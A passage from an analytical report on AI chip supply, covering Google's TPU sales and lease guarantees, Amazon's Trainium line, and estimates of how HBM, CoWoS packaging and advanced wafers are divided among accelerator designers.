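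Google adds its own margin when it sells TPUs, and Morgan Stanley expects it to be 30 percent, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* (2026). Applied to the chip alone, that margin would raise the price from $12,500 to about $17,900. A B200 has nearly the same 8-bit speed and would cost about $32,000 at Nvidia's estimated 80 percent margin. An outside buyer could therefore save a lot, even though more than 70 percent of the TPU's price would be profit for Broadcom and Google. This calculation combines several estimates, and customers buy complete systems, for which the price gap may be different.

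Broadcom also deals directly with some of Google's customers. Parekh reports that Anthropic has committed $161.2 billion to five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom.

### From renting to selling

For years, outsiders could use TPUs only by renting them in Google's cloud. Smaller cloud companies such as Fluidstack then began running them in their own data centres. Alphabet, Google's parent company, recorded its first revenue from direct sales in the second quarter of 2026 and expected most of the revenue from these deals to come in 2027, according to Investor.bg's *Целта на Alphabet за разходи за 205 млрд. долара подхрани опасенията* (2026). Alphabet sells TPUs as part of a complete system. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told analysts in October that the system includes compilers and optical networking as well as the chips, according to Haranas's *Google Cloud Sales Explode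 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026).

Oracle will be the first hyperscaler apart from Google to offer TPUs. It announced on 27 October 2026 that they would be available in its cloud in 2027, with supply growing over several years. Oracle will provide the power, cooling and data-centre network, and Parekh cites a report by The Information that Oracle is buying the chips. OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs, according to the same outlet. Another route to TPUs is Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. Crux AI has a $16.8 billion contract with Google, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, an account of Alphabet's quarterly filing.

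Haranas quotes Kurian as saying on the October call that there are over 100 "significant" TPU customers, while EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace* (2026) gives the number from the same call as nearly 100. Neither figure is strong evidence of direct sales, because Kurian said these customers start by renting TPUs in Google's cloud.

Alphabet called TPU sales a meaningful contributor to its cloud growth in the third quarter but gave no amount. According to IEEE ComSoc, Morgan Stanley forecast in August that Google would sell TPU systems drawing only 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026. The bank expected sales to rise to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027, worth $84 billion, and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028, worth $108 billion. If the forecast is roughly right, outside buyers had received only a small part of their TPUs by the end of 2026.

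### The lease guarantees

Google also helps customers get data centres for its TPUs. Developers usually have to borrow to build a data centre, and lenders want to be confident that the tenant will pay rent for many years. A young cloud company may not be creditworthy enough, so Google can promise to pay the rent if the tenant defaults. The lender can then rely on Google's credit, and Google spends nothing up front.

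*Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026) reports that these guarantees grew from up to $6.5 billion of lease payments at the end of September 2025 to up to $44 billion by July 2026. Rijo reports that Alphabet's October filing lists $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees. That figure also includes support for power equipment, so we can't tell from it exactly how much the lease guarantees have grown since July.

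While computing power is scarce, Google's risk is probably small, since a building whose tenant failed would be easy to fill. If demand for AI fell, however, several tenants might default at once, and Google might have no use for the space either.

The guarantees help most with the shortage where data centres are the bottleneck. They do not directly increase the supply of chips, which CNAS considered the tighter constraint in 2026.

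### Selling chips while short of computing power

On the October 2026 earnings call, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said Google was working to add capacity to keep up with demand. Despite limited capacity, developers' use of its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, grew 3.5 times as fast in its first week as use of Gemini 3 had, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Google planned to use more computing power from other companies in the fourth quarter, which would reduce its cloud profits, according to 网易's *谷歌母公司Alphabet(GOOGL.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the call.

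Google may be renting computing power while selling TPUs because it has chips but lacks enough buildings and electricity to run them. If so, a customer with its own data centre could switch the chips on sooner, and Google would lose little by selling them. The rapid growth of the lease guarantees fits this explanation. However, an industry analyst has claimed that Google could not get enough TPUs for itself, in which case it could have used every chip it sells.

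Google may also be selling TPUs partly for financial reasons. Direct sales can bring in revenue earlier, while renting out the same chips can bring in more over five or six years, according to EconoTimes. Alphabet spent $9.1 billion more than it took in during the third quarter, so early payment has some appeal. But the benefit isn't immediate, because Google has to buy components before it can deliver a system and collect payment. Kurian said that all of Google's TPU inventory was for contracts that customers had already signed, according to 网易, so Google can't easily keep those chips when it runs short.

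Google puts itself first when it plans ahead. In July it told analysts that it allocates computing power first to its most advanced AI development and then to its main products, including Search, YouTube and Cloud, according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). In October Pichai called the company's approach "a long-range planning process, not a short-term allocation exercise", according to TechCentral.ie's *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown* (2026).

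Google still relies on Nvidia. EconoTimes describes Nvidia's GPUs as widely used at Alphabet, and The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) reports that using TPUs alongside other companies' GPUs has helped Google expand its services. Neither gives a figure for Google's purchases in 2026, so the best guide to their scale is still Epoch AI's estimate that Google has bought 8 to 9 percent of Nvidia's data-centre products.

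### Which tests of relief the TPU passes

The TPU clearly passes the buyer test for Google. It provides about three-quarters of the company's computing power, and Google would have struggled to buy that much more from Nvidia, whose chips were already in short supply.

It probably passes for large outside buyers too. Nellis reports in *Oracle expands chip supply deal with Nvidia, adds Google and Cerebras offerings* that on the day Oracle announced its TPU offer, it also expanded its purchases of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems to "multi-gigawatt scale". Oracle evidently kept its access to Nvidia's chips despite buying TPUs. But Oracle won't offer TPUs until 2027, and a small company without a contract may see no benefit.

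It is much less clear that TPUs add to the total supply of computing power. They compete with Nvidia's GPUs for the same memory, packaging and wafers, so they add to the total only to the extent that they get more computing power out of those inputs. Google's Ironwood TPU and Nvidia's B300 each use eight stacks of HBM, but Ironwood provides 2.3 H100e and the B300 provides 2.5, so the TPU provides about 8 percent less per stack. Because the B300's stacks hold 50 percent more memory, the TPU provides nearly 40 percent more per gigabyte. However, the B300's extra memory is useful for inference, a benefit that H100e doesn't count. Most of the computing power in TPUs would probably have existed anyway as Nvidia chips.

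Total supply is more likely to grow over several years. Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, according to Rijo. These cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to chip suppliers. Still, firm orders from a second very large buyer give TSMC and the memory makers more reason to build factories than Nvidia's orders alone would. The lease guarantees could also raise the total where finished chips sit unused for lack of a building.

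The TPU's price seems to help some buyers but not the market as a whole. Morgan Stanley's forecast implies a price of about $26 billion per gigawatt for TPU systems in 2027. For Vera Rubin systems, Nellis cites a figure of up to $40 billion per gigawatt from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time. But a gigawatt of Vera Rubin may provide more computing power, so the prices per unit of computing could be closer. Google also has little reason to undercut Nvidia further as long as demand exceeds what it can supply.

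The threat of switching to TPUs may win better terms for a few large customers, but smaller buyers can't make that threat. After OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, Nvidia moved quickly to reach a new deal with it, by Parekh's account. OpenAI then said it had no current plans to use TPUs. The order of events suggests that Google's chips gave OpenAI some bargaining power, although Nvidia may have wanted the deal anyway.

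## Amazon's Trainium: a cheaper chip that is sold out

Trainium is the accelerator Amazon designs for its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). At the end of 2025, it was adding less than a quarter as much computing power as the TPU. Amazon promotes Trainium mainly as a cheaper way to do the same work, and customers have reserved nearly all the chips Amazon can make. Amazon is nevertheless buying Nvidia's GPUs by the million.

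### How Trainium differs from a TPU and a GPU

Like a TPU, a Trainium chip does most of its arithmetic in systolic arrays. It has eight large cores, which need less control circuitry than a GPU's many small ones, as *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025) explains. Trainium's arrays for 16-bit arithmetic have 128 by 128 cells, so small matrices waste less of the hardware than on Google's Ironwood. A 100-by-100 matrix fills 61 percent of a Trainium array but 15 percent of an Ironwood array.

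Each core also has small processors that run ordinary C++ code, so programmers can add operations that Amazon's designers did not foresee. Sixteen more units are dedicated to exchanging data with other chips. A GPU uses the same cores for arithmetic and communication, so its programmers have to decide how many to assign to each.

The biggest change from Trainium2 to Trainium3 is in the scale-up network. Trainium2 chips form a torus of at most 64 chips. Mixture-of-experts models run poorly on a torus because they send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, which may be on any chip. Trainium3 adds switches and connects up to 144 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator competing directly against Blackwell Ultra*, a 144-chip system spread across two racks matches the 8-bit speed of Nvidia's 72-chip GB300 system.

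Amazon also makes an air-cooled version with 64 chips. Patel and colleagues expected most Trainium3 chips installed in 2026 to go into this version, because many data centres were not ready for liquid cooling. Amazon can therefore use buildings that could not easily hold Nvidia's newest racks.

The figures for Trainium2 and Trainium3 below come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture*. The Trainium4 figures are Trainium3's multiplied by the targets Amazon gave in December 2026 for 4-bit speed and memory.

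| | Trainium2 | Trainium3 | Trainium4 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 667 | 671 | – |
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 1,299 | 2,517 | – |
| Peak 4-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | none | 2,517 | about 25,000 |
| Computing capacity (H100e) | 0.66 | 1.27 | – |
| HBM (GiB) | 96 | 144 | 288 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB a second) | 2.9 | 4.9 | 24.5 |

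Trainium3 does 8-bit arithmetic almost twice as fast as Trainium2, but it is no faster at 16-bit arithmetic. That suits Anthropic, whose engineers can train models in 8-bit arithmetic. Most other developers know how to train only in 16-bit, according to Patel and colleagues.

Two Trainium3 chips together have about the same computing capacity as one Nvidia B300 (2.5 H100e), and the same amount of memory in the same number of stacks. So if memory is the scarce part, making Trainium3s instead of B300s barely changes the world's total computing capacity. The B300 does have an advantage in 4-bit arithmetic because, unlike Trainium3, it does 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit.

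### The Neuron software

Neuron, Amazon's counterpart to CUDA, includes a compiler, libraries of ready-made operations, and NKI, a language for writing the most demanding parts of a model by hand. Until recently, PyTorch programs ran on Trainium only through a translation layer, which did not support PyTorch's own tools for spreading a model over many chips. Amazon announced direct support for PyTorch in December 2025. It has since released TorchNeuron, an open-source tool that lets PyTorch programs run without being rewritten, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

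As with TPUs, getting a program to run on Trainium is much easier than getting it to run fast. At the December 2025 launch, Amazon said that automatically compiled code reached 43 percent of Trainium3's peak 16-bit speed when training some ordinary models, and 20 to 30 percent with mixture-of-experts models. Hand-written NKI code reached about 60 percent with the ordinary models and over 40 percent with mixture-of-experts models.

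Customers' experience fits those numbers. iDNES.cz's *Amazon dodá své čipy do firemních datových center. Míří na zákazníky Nvidie*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, quotes Joe Fioti, head of the software firm Luminal. He generated images faster and more cheaply on Trainium2 than on a comparable Nvidia chip, but found it very hard to get that performance. The start-up Reactor took several months to move one of its models to Trainium, and another software firm gave up despite Amazon's help.

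Amazon has put the needs of its biggest customer, Anthropic, first. At launch, Trainium3's software presented each chip to programmers as at least four separate devices with no more than 36 gigabytes of memory each. Anthropic's engineers like this because it gives them precise control, but a researcher with a small experiment may have to split a model across several devices when it would fit on a single H100. Amazon planned to offer the whole chip as one device by mid-2026, but Patel and colleagues wrote that this was not a high priority for Anthropic.

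### Project Rainier

Project Rainier, a cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic, had roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips in October 2025 (Carroll, 2025, *Amazon earnings beat Wall Street's expectations as its cloud finds altitude*), and Amazon planned to expand it to up to a million. Those 500,000 chips provide about as much computing power as 330,000 Nvidia H100s or 16 Ironwood pods.

Rainier's basic unit is a group of 64 chips in two racks, wired as a 4 × 4 × 4 torus. Each chip can send about 640 gigabytes a second within its group but only about 25 over the slower network that connects the groups. To train one model on many groups, engineers can give each group a few of the model's layers, so that only the results passing from one set of layers to the next cross the slower network. This technique, called pipeline parallelism, makes the code hard to maintain and debug. Amazon's network design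 relies on its largest customers having engineers who can manage that difficulty.

Anthropic had trained earlier Claude models on TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon’s big AI investment* reports that the company agreed to use Rainier for the next version. Constellation Research's *AWS re:Invent 2025 to feature Trainium3, scaling secure AI agents* also describes Rainier as a cluster for training the next Claude. These accounts are good evidence that Amazon built the cluster to train Claude, but they don't show how much of any finished model Anthropic trained there. Inference also shaped the design. Patel and colleagues say Anthropic preferred the 64-chip groups because the models it was running for users needed them.

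In 2025 it took dozens of Anthropic's developers, with help from Amazon's staff, to get more than a million Trainium chips running, according to iDNES.cz. Amazon had installed about 1.4 million Trainium2s by February 2026, so Anthropic probably used most of them.

### What the price-performance claims compare

In April 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that Trainium2 had about 30 percent better price-performance than comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3 was 30 to 40 percent better than Trainium2. Amazon's published excerpt doesn't name the GPUs or the workload. A 30 percent gain means the same work costs about 23 percent less (1 / 1.3 = 0.77). AWS sets the rental prices of both its GPUs and its own chips, so part of the saving may come from a smaller profit margin on Trainium.

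The claim for Trainium3 compares it with Amazon's own Trainium2. The gain must depend heavily on the workload, because Trainium3 has 1.9 times the 8-bit speed and 1.7 times the memory bandwidth of Trainium2 but the same 16-bit speed. If a customer's work runs 1.7 times as fast and performance per dollar improves by 30 to 40 percent, Trainium3 costs 21 to 31 percent more to rent. At that price, a customer limited by 16-bit arithmetic would do better to stay with Trainium2.

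We also can't combine the two claims to conclude that Trainium3 is 70 to 80 percent better value than Nvidia's current chips, because Jassy compared Trainium2 with rival GPUs of the time, and Nvidia has improved its chips since.

Poorly tuned software could cancel the 30 percent gain. Suppose that figure assumes hand-tuned code on both chips, and that such code reaches 60 percent of Trainium's peak speed. A customer whose code reaches only 43 percent would get 1.3 × 43/60 = 0.93 times the value of a well-tuned GPU.

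Outside estimates also favour Trainium, but by a smaller margin than the chip prices suggest. iDNES.cz cites SemiAnalysis's estimate that a Trainium3 costs $20,000 to $25,000 and Nvidia's GB200 $53,000. These prices probably include a share of the server and network, since Amazon pays only about $4,000 for a Trainium2 chip. Because the GB200 is much faster, the gap is narrower per H100e, at about $16,000 to $20,000 for Trainium3 and $23,000 for the GB200, which makes Amazon's chip 15 to 30 percent cheaper. SemiAnalysis puts the advantage at about 14 percent after including operating costs and the chips' performance in practice.

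More recently, Trainium3 beat the newer GB300 on performance per dollar in SemiAnalysis's public inference benchmark, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026). The benchmark does not test training.

Much of Trainium's low cost comes from how Amazon buys parts. Its chip unit, Annapurna, buys the components for most Trainium3 chips directly, so Amazon doesn't pay as large a margin as Google pays Broadcom. Amazon also gets shares in some suppliers for placing large orders. Patel and colleagues estimate that the shares amounted to a discount of about 23 percent on connection chips from one supplier, Astera Labs.

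### The order book

Jassy said in April that customers had committed to spend over $225 billion on Trainium. Trainium2 had largely sold out, and Trainium3, which had started shipping at the beginning of the year, was nearly fully subscribed. Customers had also reserved much of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from broad availability. By October the commitments were more than 20 times as large as a year earlier, according to *Amazon Perbesar Ambisi Bisnis Cip, Bezos Bidik Pilar Keempat* (2026), an article in the Indonesian newspaper JawaPos.

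Customers have promised to spend the $225 billion over several years, and most of it probably comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Infobae reports that the business still depends largely on these two labs, though Uber, Pinterest and Nasdaq also use the chips. If either lab ran short of money, Amazon might not collect the full amount.

The fact that Trainium is sold out is weaker evidence of its quality than it sounds, because customers take whatever computing power they can get during a shortage, and Amazon's supply is limited too. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, named TSMC's capacity as one of the main obstacles. The reservations for Trainium4 are stronger evidence, because customers made them after using earlier versions and could have waited to see what Nvidia would offer in late 2027.

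Because Trainium is sold out, its lower price doesn't help new customers, and AWS, like Google, has little reason to cut prices further. Amazon expects to keep much of the benefit itself. In his April letter to shareholders, Jassy predicted that Trainium would save the company tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending, according to ServerNews' *Глава Amazon допустил продажу собственных чипов сторонним заказчикам*. He also expected an operating margin several percentage points higher than with other companies' chips.

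### Why the $25 billion can't be compared with Nvidia's sales

Amazon said in April that its chip business had an annual revenue run rate (the latest quarter's revenue multiplied by four) of over $20 billion. The rate passed $25 billion in the second quarter, according to Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR*. The business includes Trainium, the general-purpose processor Graviton, and Nitro, which is hardware for networking and security. Amazon did not give Trainium's share.

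Amazon earns its Trainium revenue by renting out chips, while Nvidia earns its revenue mostly by selling them. If a chip sells for $20,000 or rents for $8,000 a year, a seller records the full $20,000 immediately. A cloud company records $8,000 in the first year and $40,000 over five years, but that rent also pays for electricity and the building. When a company is adding chips quickly, its rental revenue therefore understates how much hardware it is installing.

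To correct for this, Jassy estimated that the business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it sold the chips it made in 2026 to AWS and other customers. That figure still includes Graviton and Nitro, and it depends on the prices Amazon assumed. Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in just one quarter of 2026, according to the JawaPos article.

### Trainium3SR and Trainium4

In December 2026 Amazon introduced Trainium3SR, a chip that only generates text. An ordinary Trainium3 first processes the user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and Trainium3SR then generates the response. Like Groq's inference chip, Trainium3SR has no HBM and keeps data in SRAM, a fast type of memory on the processor die. A full system has 512 gigabytes of SRAM and reads 41,000 terabytes a second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*.

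Amazon demonstrated the system with its own language model, Ergo. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Ergo generated 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 with both chips. The new system has nearly 60 times the memory bandwidth of a 144-chip Trainium3 server, but Ergo ran only about 5.5 times as fast. Something other than memory bandwidth, perhaps communication between chips, now seems to limit the speed.

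Trainium3SR avoids one of the scarcest parts of an accelerator, but the SRAM it uses instead takes up much more silicon. Even at four bits each, Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights would fill about 550 gigabytes, which is more than one system can hold even before it stores any users' conversations. Amazon therefore probably needs at least two systems, and the wafers to make them, for each copy of Ergo. Trainium3SR is still in limited preview, so it had added little computing power by the end of 2026.

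Amazon also raised its targets for Trainium4, from six to ten times Trainium3's 4-bit speed and from four to five times its memory bandwidth. The speed target is less impressive than it sounds because Trainium3 is unusually slow at 4-bit arithmetic. Amazon promises twice the power efficiency. If that applied to 4-bit work, a chip ten times as fast would draw five times as much power, so Amazon may be measuring efficiency on something else.

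The first Trainium4 servers should go into production in the second half of 2027. Each chip will use eight stacks of HBM, up from four, according to Patel and colleagues. Some versions will also connect the chips with Nvidia's NVLink technology.

### Selling Trainium and buying two million GPUs

Amazon also intends to start selling Trainium systems in late 2027 for use in other companies' data centres. Jassy announced this in October 2026 but gave no prices. TSMC gives Amazon a limited allocation each year, so every chip Amazon sells is one it can't rent out. Jassy described the same choice that Google faces, between early revenue from sales and more revenue later from renting, and said Amazon would probably review the balance every year. As with TPUs, the sales could put some chips to use sooner but won't by themselves increase the total number.

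AWS plans to install another two million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028. AWS and Nvidia announced this in August, according to IT-Online's *AWS and Nvidia to deliver 2m more GPUs and AI infrastructure* (2026), and AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, repeated it in December. Even if these GPUs were no faster than the B300, they would provide 5 million H100e, twice the computing power Amazon owned at the end of 2025.

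Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that Garman also said AWS installs an AI chip every 14 seconds. That is about 2.25 million a year. At that pace, one million would be Nvidia GPUs. If the rest were all Trainium3s, Nvidia would supply about 44 percent of Amazon's new chips but around 60 percent of its new computing capacity. The real split could be quite different, since both companies have faster chips on the way and Amazon is likely to speed up its building.

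Trainium is not close to replacing Nvidia's chips at Amazon, even though Amazon has strong financial reasons to prefer its own. The switch is easiest where AWS chooses the hardware. Bedrock, AWS's service for using ready-made AI models, runs most of its inference on Trainium, and customers who only want a model's answer don't need to know which chip produced it. Customers who rent GPUs directly are harder to switch because they often have their own software built for CUDA. According to 聯合新聞網's *AWS自研新晶片效能增10倍 2年內部署200萬顆輝達GPU* (2026), Garman said GPU customers most often ask whether AWS can provide more computing power.

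But the GPU order doesn't prove that customers would refuse more Trainium chips. Jassy said in the summer that Amazon would not be able to meet all of its demand in 2026 even with $220 billion of capital spending, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. A company that short of capacity would buy Nvidia's chips even if its customers were happy with either kind. Reactor, for one, is waiting for more Trainium chips before it moves more of its work from Nvidia's.

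## The packaging, memory and wafers that rival chips share

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers, which carry processor dies made on 3 to 5 nm nodes. A designer could outbid a phone maker for more wafers, but for more packaging or memory it mostly had to outbid another AI chip designer.

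### How Epoch AI estimates each designer's share

Epoch AI starts with the number of chips each designer produced and works out which parts they needed. For memory, the calculation is:

$$\text{HBM cost} = \frac{\text{chips} \times \text{gigabytes per chip} \times \text{price per gigabyte}}{\text{packaging yield}}$$

Yield is the share of packages that pass their tests, and each package that fails wastes its memory. A million B300s hold 288 million gigabytes, which would cost $4.3 billion at about $15 a gigabyte, the price implied by Epoch AI's cost estimate for the B200. If 5 percent of packages fail, the memory needed to produce a million working B300s costs $4.5 billion, or 13 percent of the $35 billion HBM market of 2025.

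The total supply of each part is also an estimate. For wafers, Epoch AI divides TSMC's revenue from each node by an estimated price per wafer, such as $20,000 at 3 nm, and adds about a tenth for other foundries. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI draws a straight line between analysts' year-end estimates. It also allows for the time between using the parts and selling the chip. A chip sold in April used its memory and packaging about eight weeks earlier and its wafers about ten weeks earlier, so most of those parts count towards the previous quarter.

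The most detailed version of the model gives these shares for 2025. Amazon's packaging figure is the total minus the figures for the other three designers.

| Designer | CoWoS packaging | HBM (by value) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 59% | 69% |
| Google | 13% | 8% |
| AMD | 9% | 7% |
| Amazon | about 7% | 6% |
| All four | 87% | 90% |

This version puts the four designers' share of advanced wafers at about 10 percent, and Nvidia used roughly three-quarters of that share. Nvidia's share of HBM was only 46 percent in 2024. It then rose because a B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 in an H100, and because US export controls shut Chinese buyers out of the market at the end of 2024.

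The weakest part of the model is its assumptions about unsold stock. Epoch AI counts the parts in about 700,000 H200s that Nvidia reportedly still held at the end of 2025, and in 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it made for China and could not sell after new US restrictions in April. Epoch AI also has to guess how much of Nvidia's $3.8 billion of raw materials was HBM. It makes no such adjustment for Google and Amazon, because their suppliers hold the stock, so it probably understates their shares.

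Other full-year estimates are close to Epoch AI's. TrendForce attributes 68 percent of HBM to Nvidia, 10 percent to AMD, 9 percent to Google and 8 percent to Amazon. JP Morgan estimates that Broadcom used 96,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 for Google, but Broadcom's total may include chips for Meta. Epoch AI is more confident in its annual figures than in its quarterly ones.

### When one more TPU means one fewer GPU

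If AI chip designers already use all the available packaging and memory, each additional TPU Google makes uses parts that would otherwise have gone into another company's accelerator. How true this is depends on the year and the part.

In the two quarters spanning the winter of 2024–25, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used 98 to 99 percent of CoWoS packaging capacity, so more for one would have meant less for the others. Their share fell to about 84 percent after TSMC expanded. Memory was less constrained at first. Throughout 2024 the four designers used only about two-thirds of the world's HBM, and Chinese companies bought much of the rest. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, just before the export controls took effect. Google could then have taken memory from Chinese buyers without reducing the number of GPUs in the United States. By the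 fourth quarter of 2025 the four designers were using about 97 percent of HBM, so more memory for TPUs would have meant less for Nvidia, AMD or Amazon.

Even then, the exchange isn't one for one, because chips use different amounts of memory. The table compares the computing power of three chips for the same amount of memory, based on their makers' specifications.

| | Nvidia B300 | TPU v7 | Trainium3 |
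|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity (H100e) | 2.53 | 2.33 | 1.27 |
| HBM (gigabytes) | 288 | 192 | 144 |
| H100e per 1,000 gigabytes | 8.8 | 12.1 | 8.8 |
| H100e per HBM stack | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chips from 288 million gigabytes | 1 million | 1.5 million | 2 million |
| Combined capacity of those chips (H100e) | 2.5 million | 3.5 million | 2.5 million |

The TPU does better than the B300 per gigabyte of memory but slightly worse per stack, because its stacks have 8 layers and the B300's have 12. The per-gigabyte comparison applies if memory makers run short of silicon for the layers, and the per-stack comparison applies if they run short of capacity to stack them.

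The mix of chips therefore has only a small effect on total computing capacity. If 8 percent of the world's HBM went into TPU v7s and the rest into B300s, the total would be about 3 percent higher than if all of it went into B300s. If 30 percent went into TPU v7s, the total would be about 11 percent higher. If the number of HBM stacks were the limit instead, both mixes would lower the total slightly.

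These gains are in peak speed, and many of them disappear when the chips generate text. The 288 million gigabytes of memory can hold the same number of models and conversations whichever processors use it. Memory bandwidth, which usually limits the speed of text generation, also varies less than peak speed. Together, 1.5 million TPU v7s read about 11 million terabytes a second from memory, and 2 million Trainium3s read 9.8 million. The TPUs' advantage over Trainium3 is 38 percent in peak speed but only 12 percent in bandwidth. The B300 also runs agents better than one would expect from its peak speed. The extra computing capacity from TPUs would therefore help much more with training than with inference.

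H100e may soon become an even worse guide. Several designers are considering 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones for their 2027 chips, according to UDN's *HBM供應吃緊 上修2027年價格展望 預估ASP年增達121%* (2026), a Taiwanese report on TrendForce's research. The same number of memory dies would then fill 50 percent more stacks. If the other parts were available, designers could ship 50 percent more chips, which would raise the world's H100e without adding any memory. Each gigabit would also cost 10 to 20 percent more, because every stack needs a base die however many layers it has.

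So far, in-house chips have been moving towards more memory. TrendForce expects their HBM to increase from 96 or 192 gigabytes per chip to 216 or 288 in 2026. A TPU with 288 gigabytes would have 50% more memory than a TPU v7, so it would have to be at least 50% faster to keep the same advantage per gigabyte.

### Everyone moves to 3 nm

Wafers were plentiful when the shortage began. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reports that in mid-2023 TSMC was using less than 70 percent of its 5 nm capacity, and that Nvidia ordered wafers well before anyone could package them. By 2026 wafers had become scarce too, largely because the main accelerator designers moved to the same node at about the same time.

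Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell GPU, uses a 4 nm process from TSMC's 5 nm family, while Google's TPU v7 and Amazon's Trainium3 use 3 nm. Google and Amazon's chips competed with Blackwell GPUs for memory and packaging but not directly for wafers. Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs also use 3 nm, so Google and Amazon now compete with Nvidia for wafers too.

*The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI will take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027. These shares are much higher than Epoch AI's 12 percent for 2025, partly because they count the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. They also leave out the 5 nm family, which had most of the world's advanced capacity and made most of the AI chips of 2025. As AI's share rises, less capacity is left to take from phones. TSMC also can't add 3 nm lines quickly, because it must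 build more cleanroom space before installing the machines.

A company with its own chip design can still run short of parts if it orders late. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that Nvidia noticed the tightening early and reserved wafers, packaging, HBM, circuit boards and the special glass fibre used in the boards. Google and others were slower to secure critical components, and shortages then held back their growth. This supports the industry analyst's claim that Google could not get enough TPUs for itself.

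Nvidia, which has about $390 billion of supply commitments, has kept much of that lead. Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain* estimates that it secured about 650,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, up from Epoch AI's estimate of 377,000 for 2025. Creative Strategies describes this as roughly half of TSMC's output, but Epoch AI's capacity figures imply a total of about a million wafers, which would make Nvidia's share nearly two-thirds. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight as AWS, MediaTek, TPU shift* (Chen, 2026) reports that Amazon's chip unit had more 3 nm wafer capacity by September, but the same supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple still had most of TSMC's advanced capacity.

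### Memory gets more expensive

Sean (2026), in *TrendForce sees HBM prices up 122% in 2027 as wafers run short*, reports a forecast that the average price of HBM will rise from $1.67 per gigabit to $3.70, partly because of a shift to HBM4, a newer and more expensive generation. Analysts cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) gave lower forecasts, expecting contract prices to rise by more than 50 percent.

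If the average prices applied to today's chips, the memory in a B300 would cost about $8,500 instead of $3,850, and the memory in a TPU v7 about $5,700 instead of $2,600. That would add about 11 percent to the price of a B300 and 25 percent to the roughly $12,500 that Google pays for a TPU. Expensive memory therefore reduces the price advantage of in-house chips, because companies that design their own chips avoid Nvidia's profit margin but still pay the memory makers'.

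HBM output is hard to expand because HBM uses about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, the main memory of computers and phones. Memory makers used to accept this because HBM was more profitable. In 2026 ordinary DRAM became so expensive that its margins nearly matched or exceeded those on HBM, according to Chiam and colleagues, so buyers have to pay more to get factories to switch to HBM. TrendForce (2026) expects HBM output to grow by 50 to 60 percent in 2027 and still fall short of demand. That growth may not produce many more chips, because each chip is getting more memory. Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, should have 384 gigabytes of HBM, a third more than a B300. If output grew by 55 percent and every chip's memory by a third, designers could make only 16 percent more chips.

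In another forecast, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) projects that memory and storage chips will take 47 percent of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, while total spending rises by 50 percent. These figures imply that the companies would spend about 9 percent less on everything else, including processors and buildings. The companies might well change their plans first, but the forecast shows how much of a larger budget could go to higher memory prices.

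Rivals have not kept Nvidia's prices down either. Nvidia plans to raise server prices by more than 15 percent in early 2027, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TrendForce.

### Packaging outside TSMC

Of the three scarce parts, packaging has the most alternatives to TSMC. Packaging specialists such as SPIL and Amkor can do some of the work, and Nvidia used Amkor for H200s intended for China. Intel has a rival technology called EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges instead of one large silicon layer beneath them. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon and Google are adopting EMIB for Trainium and the TPU, to different degrees.

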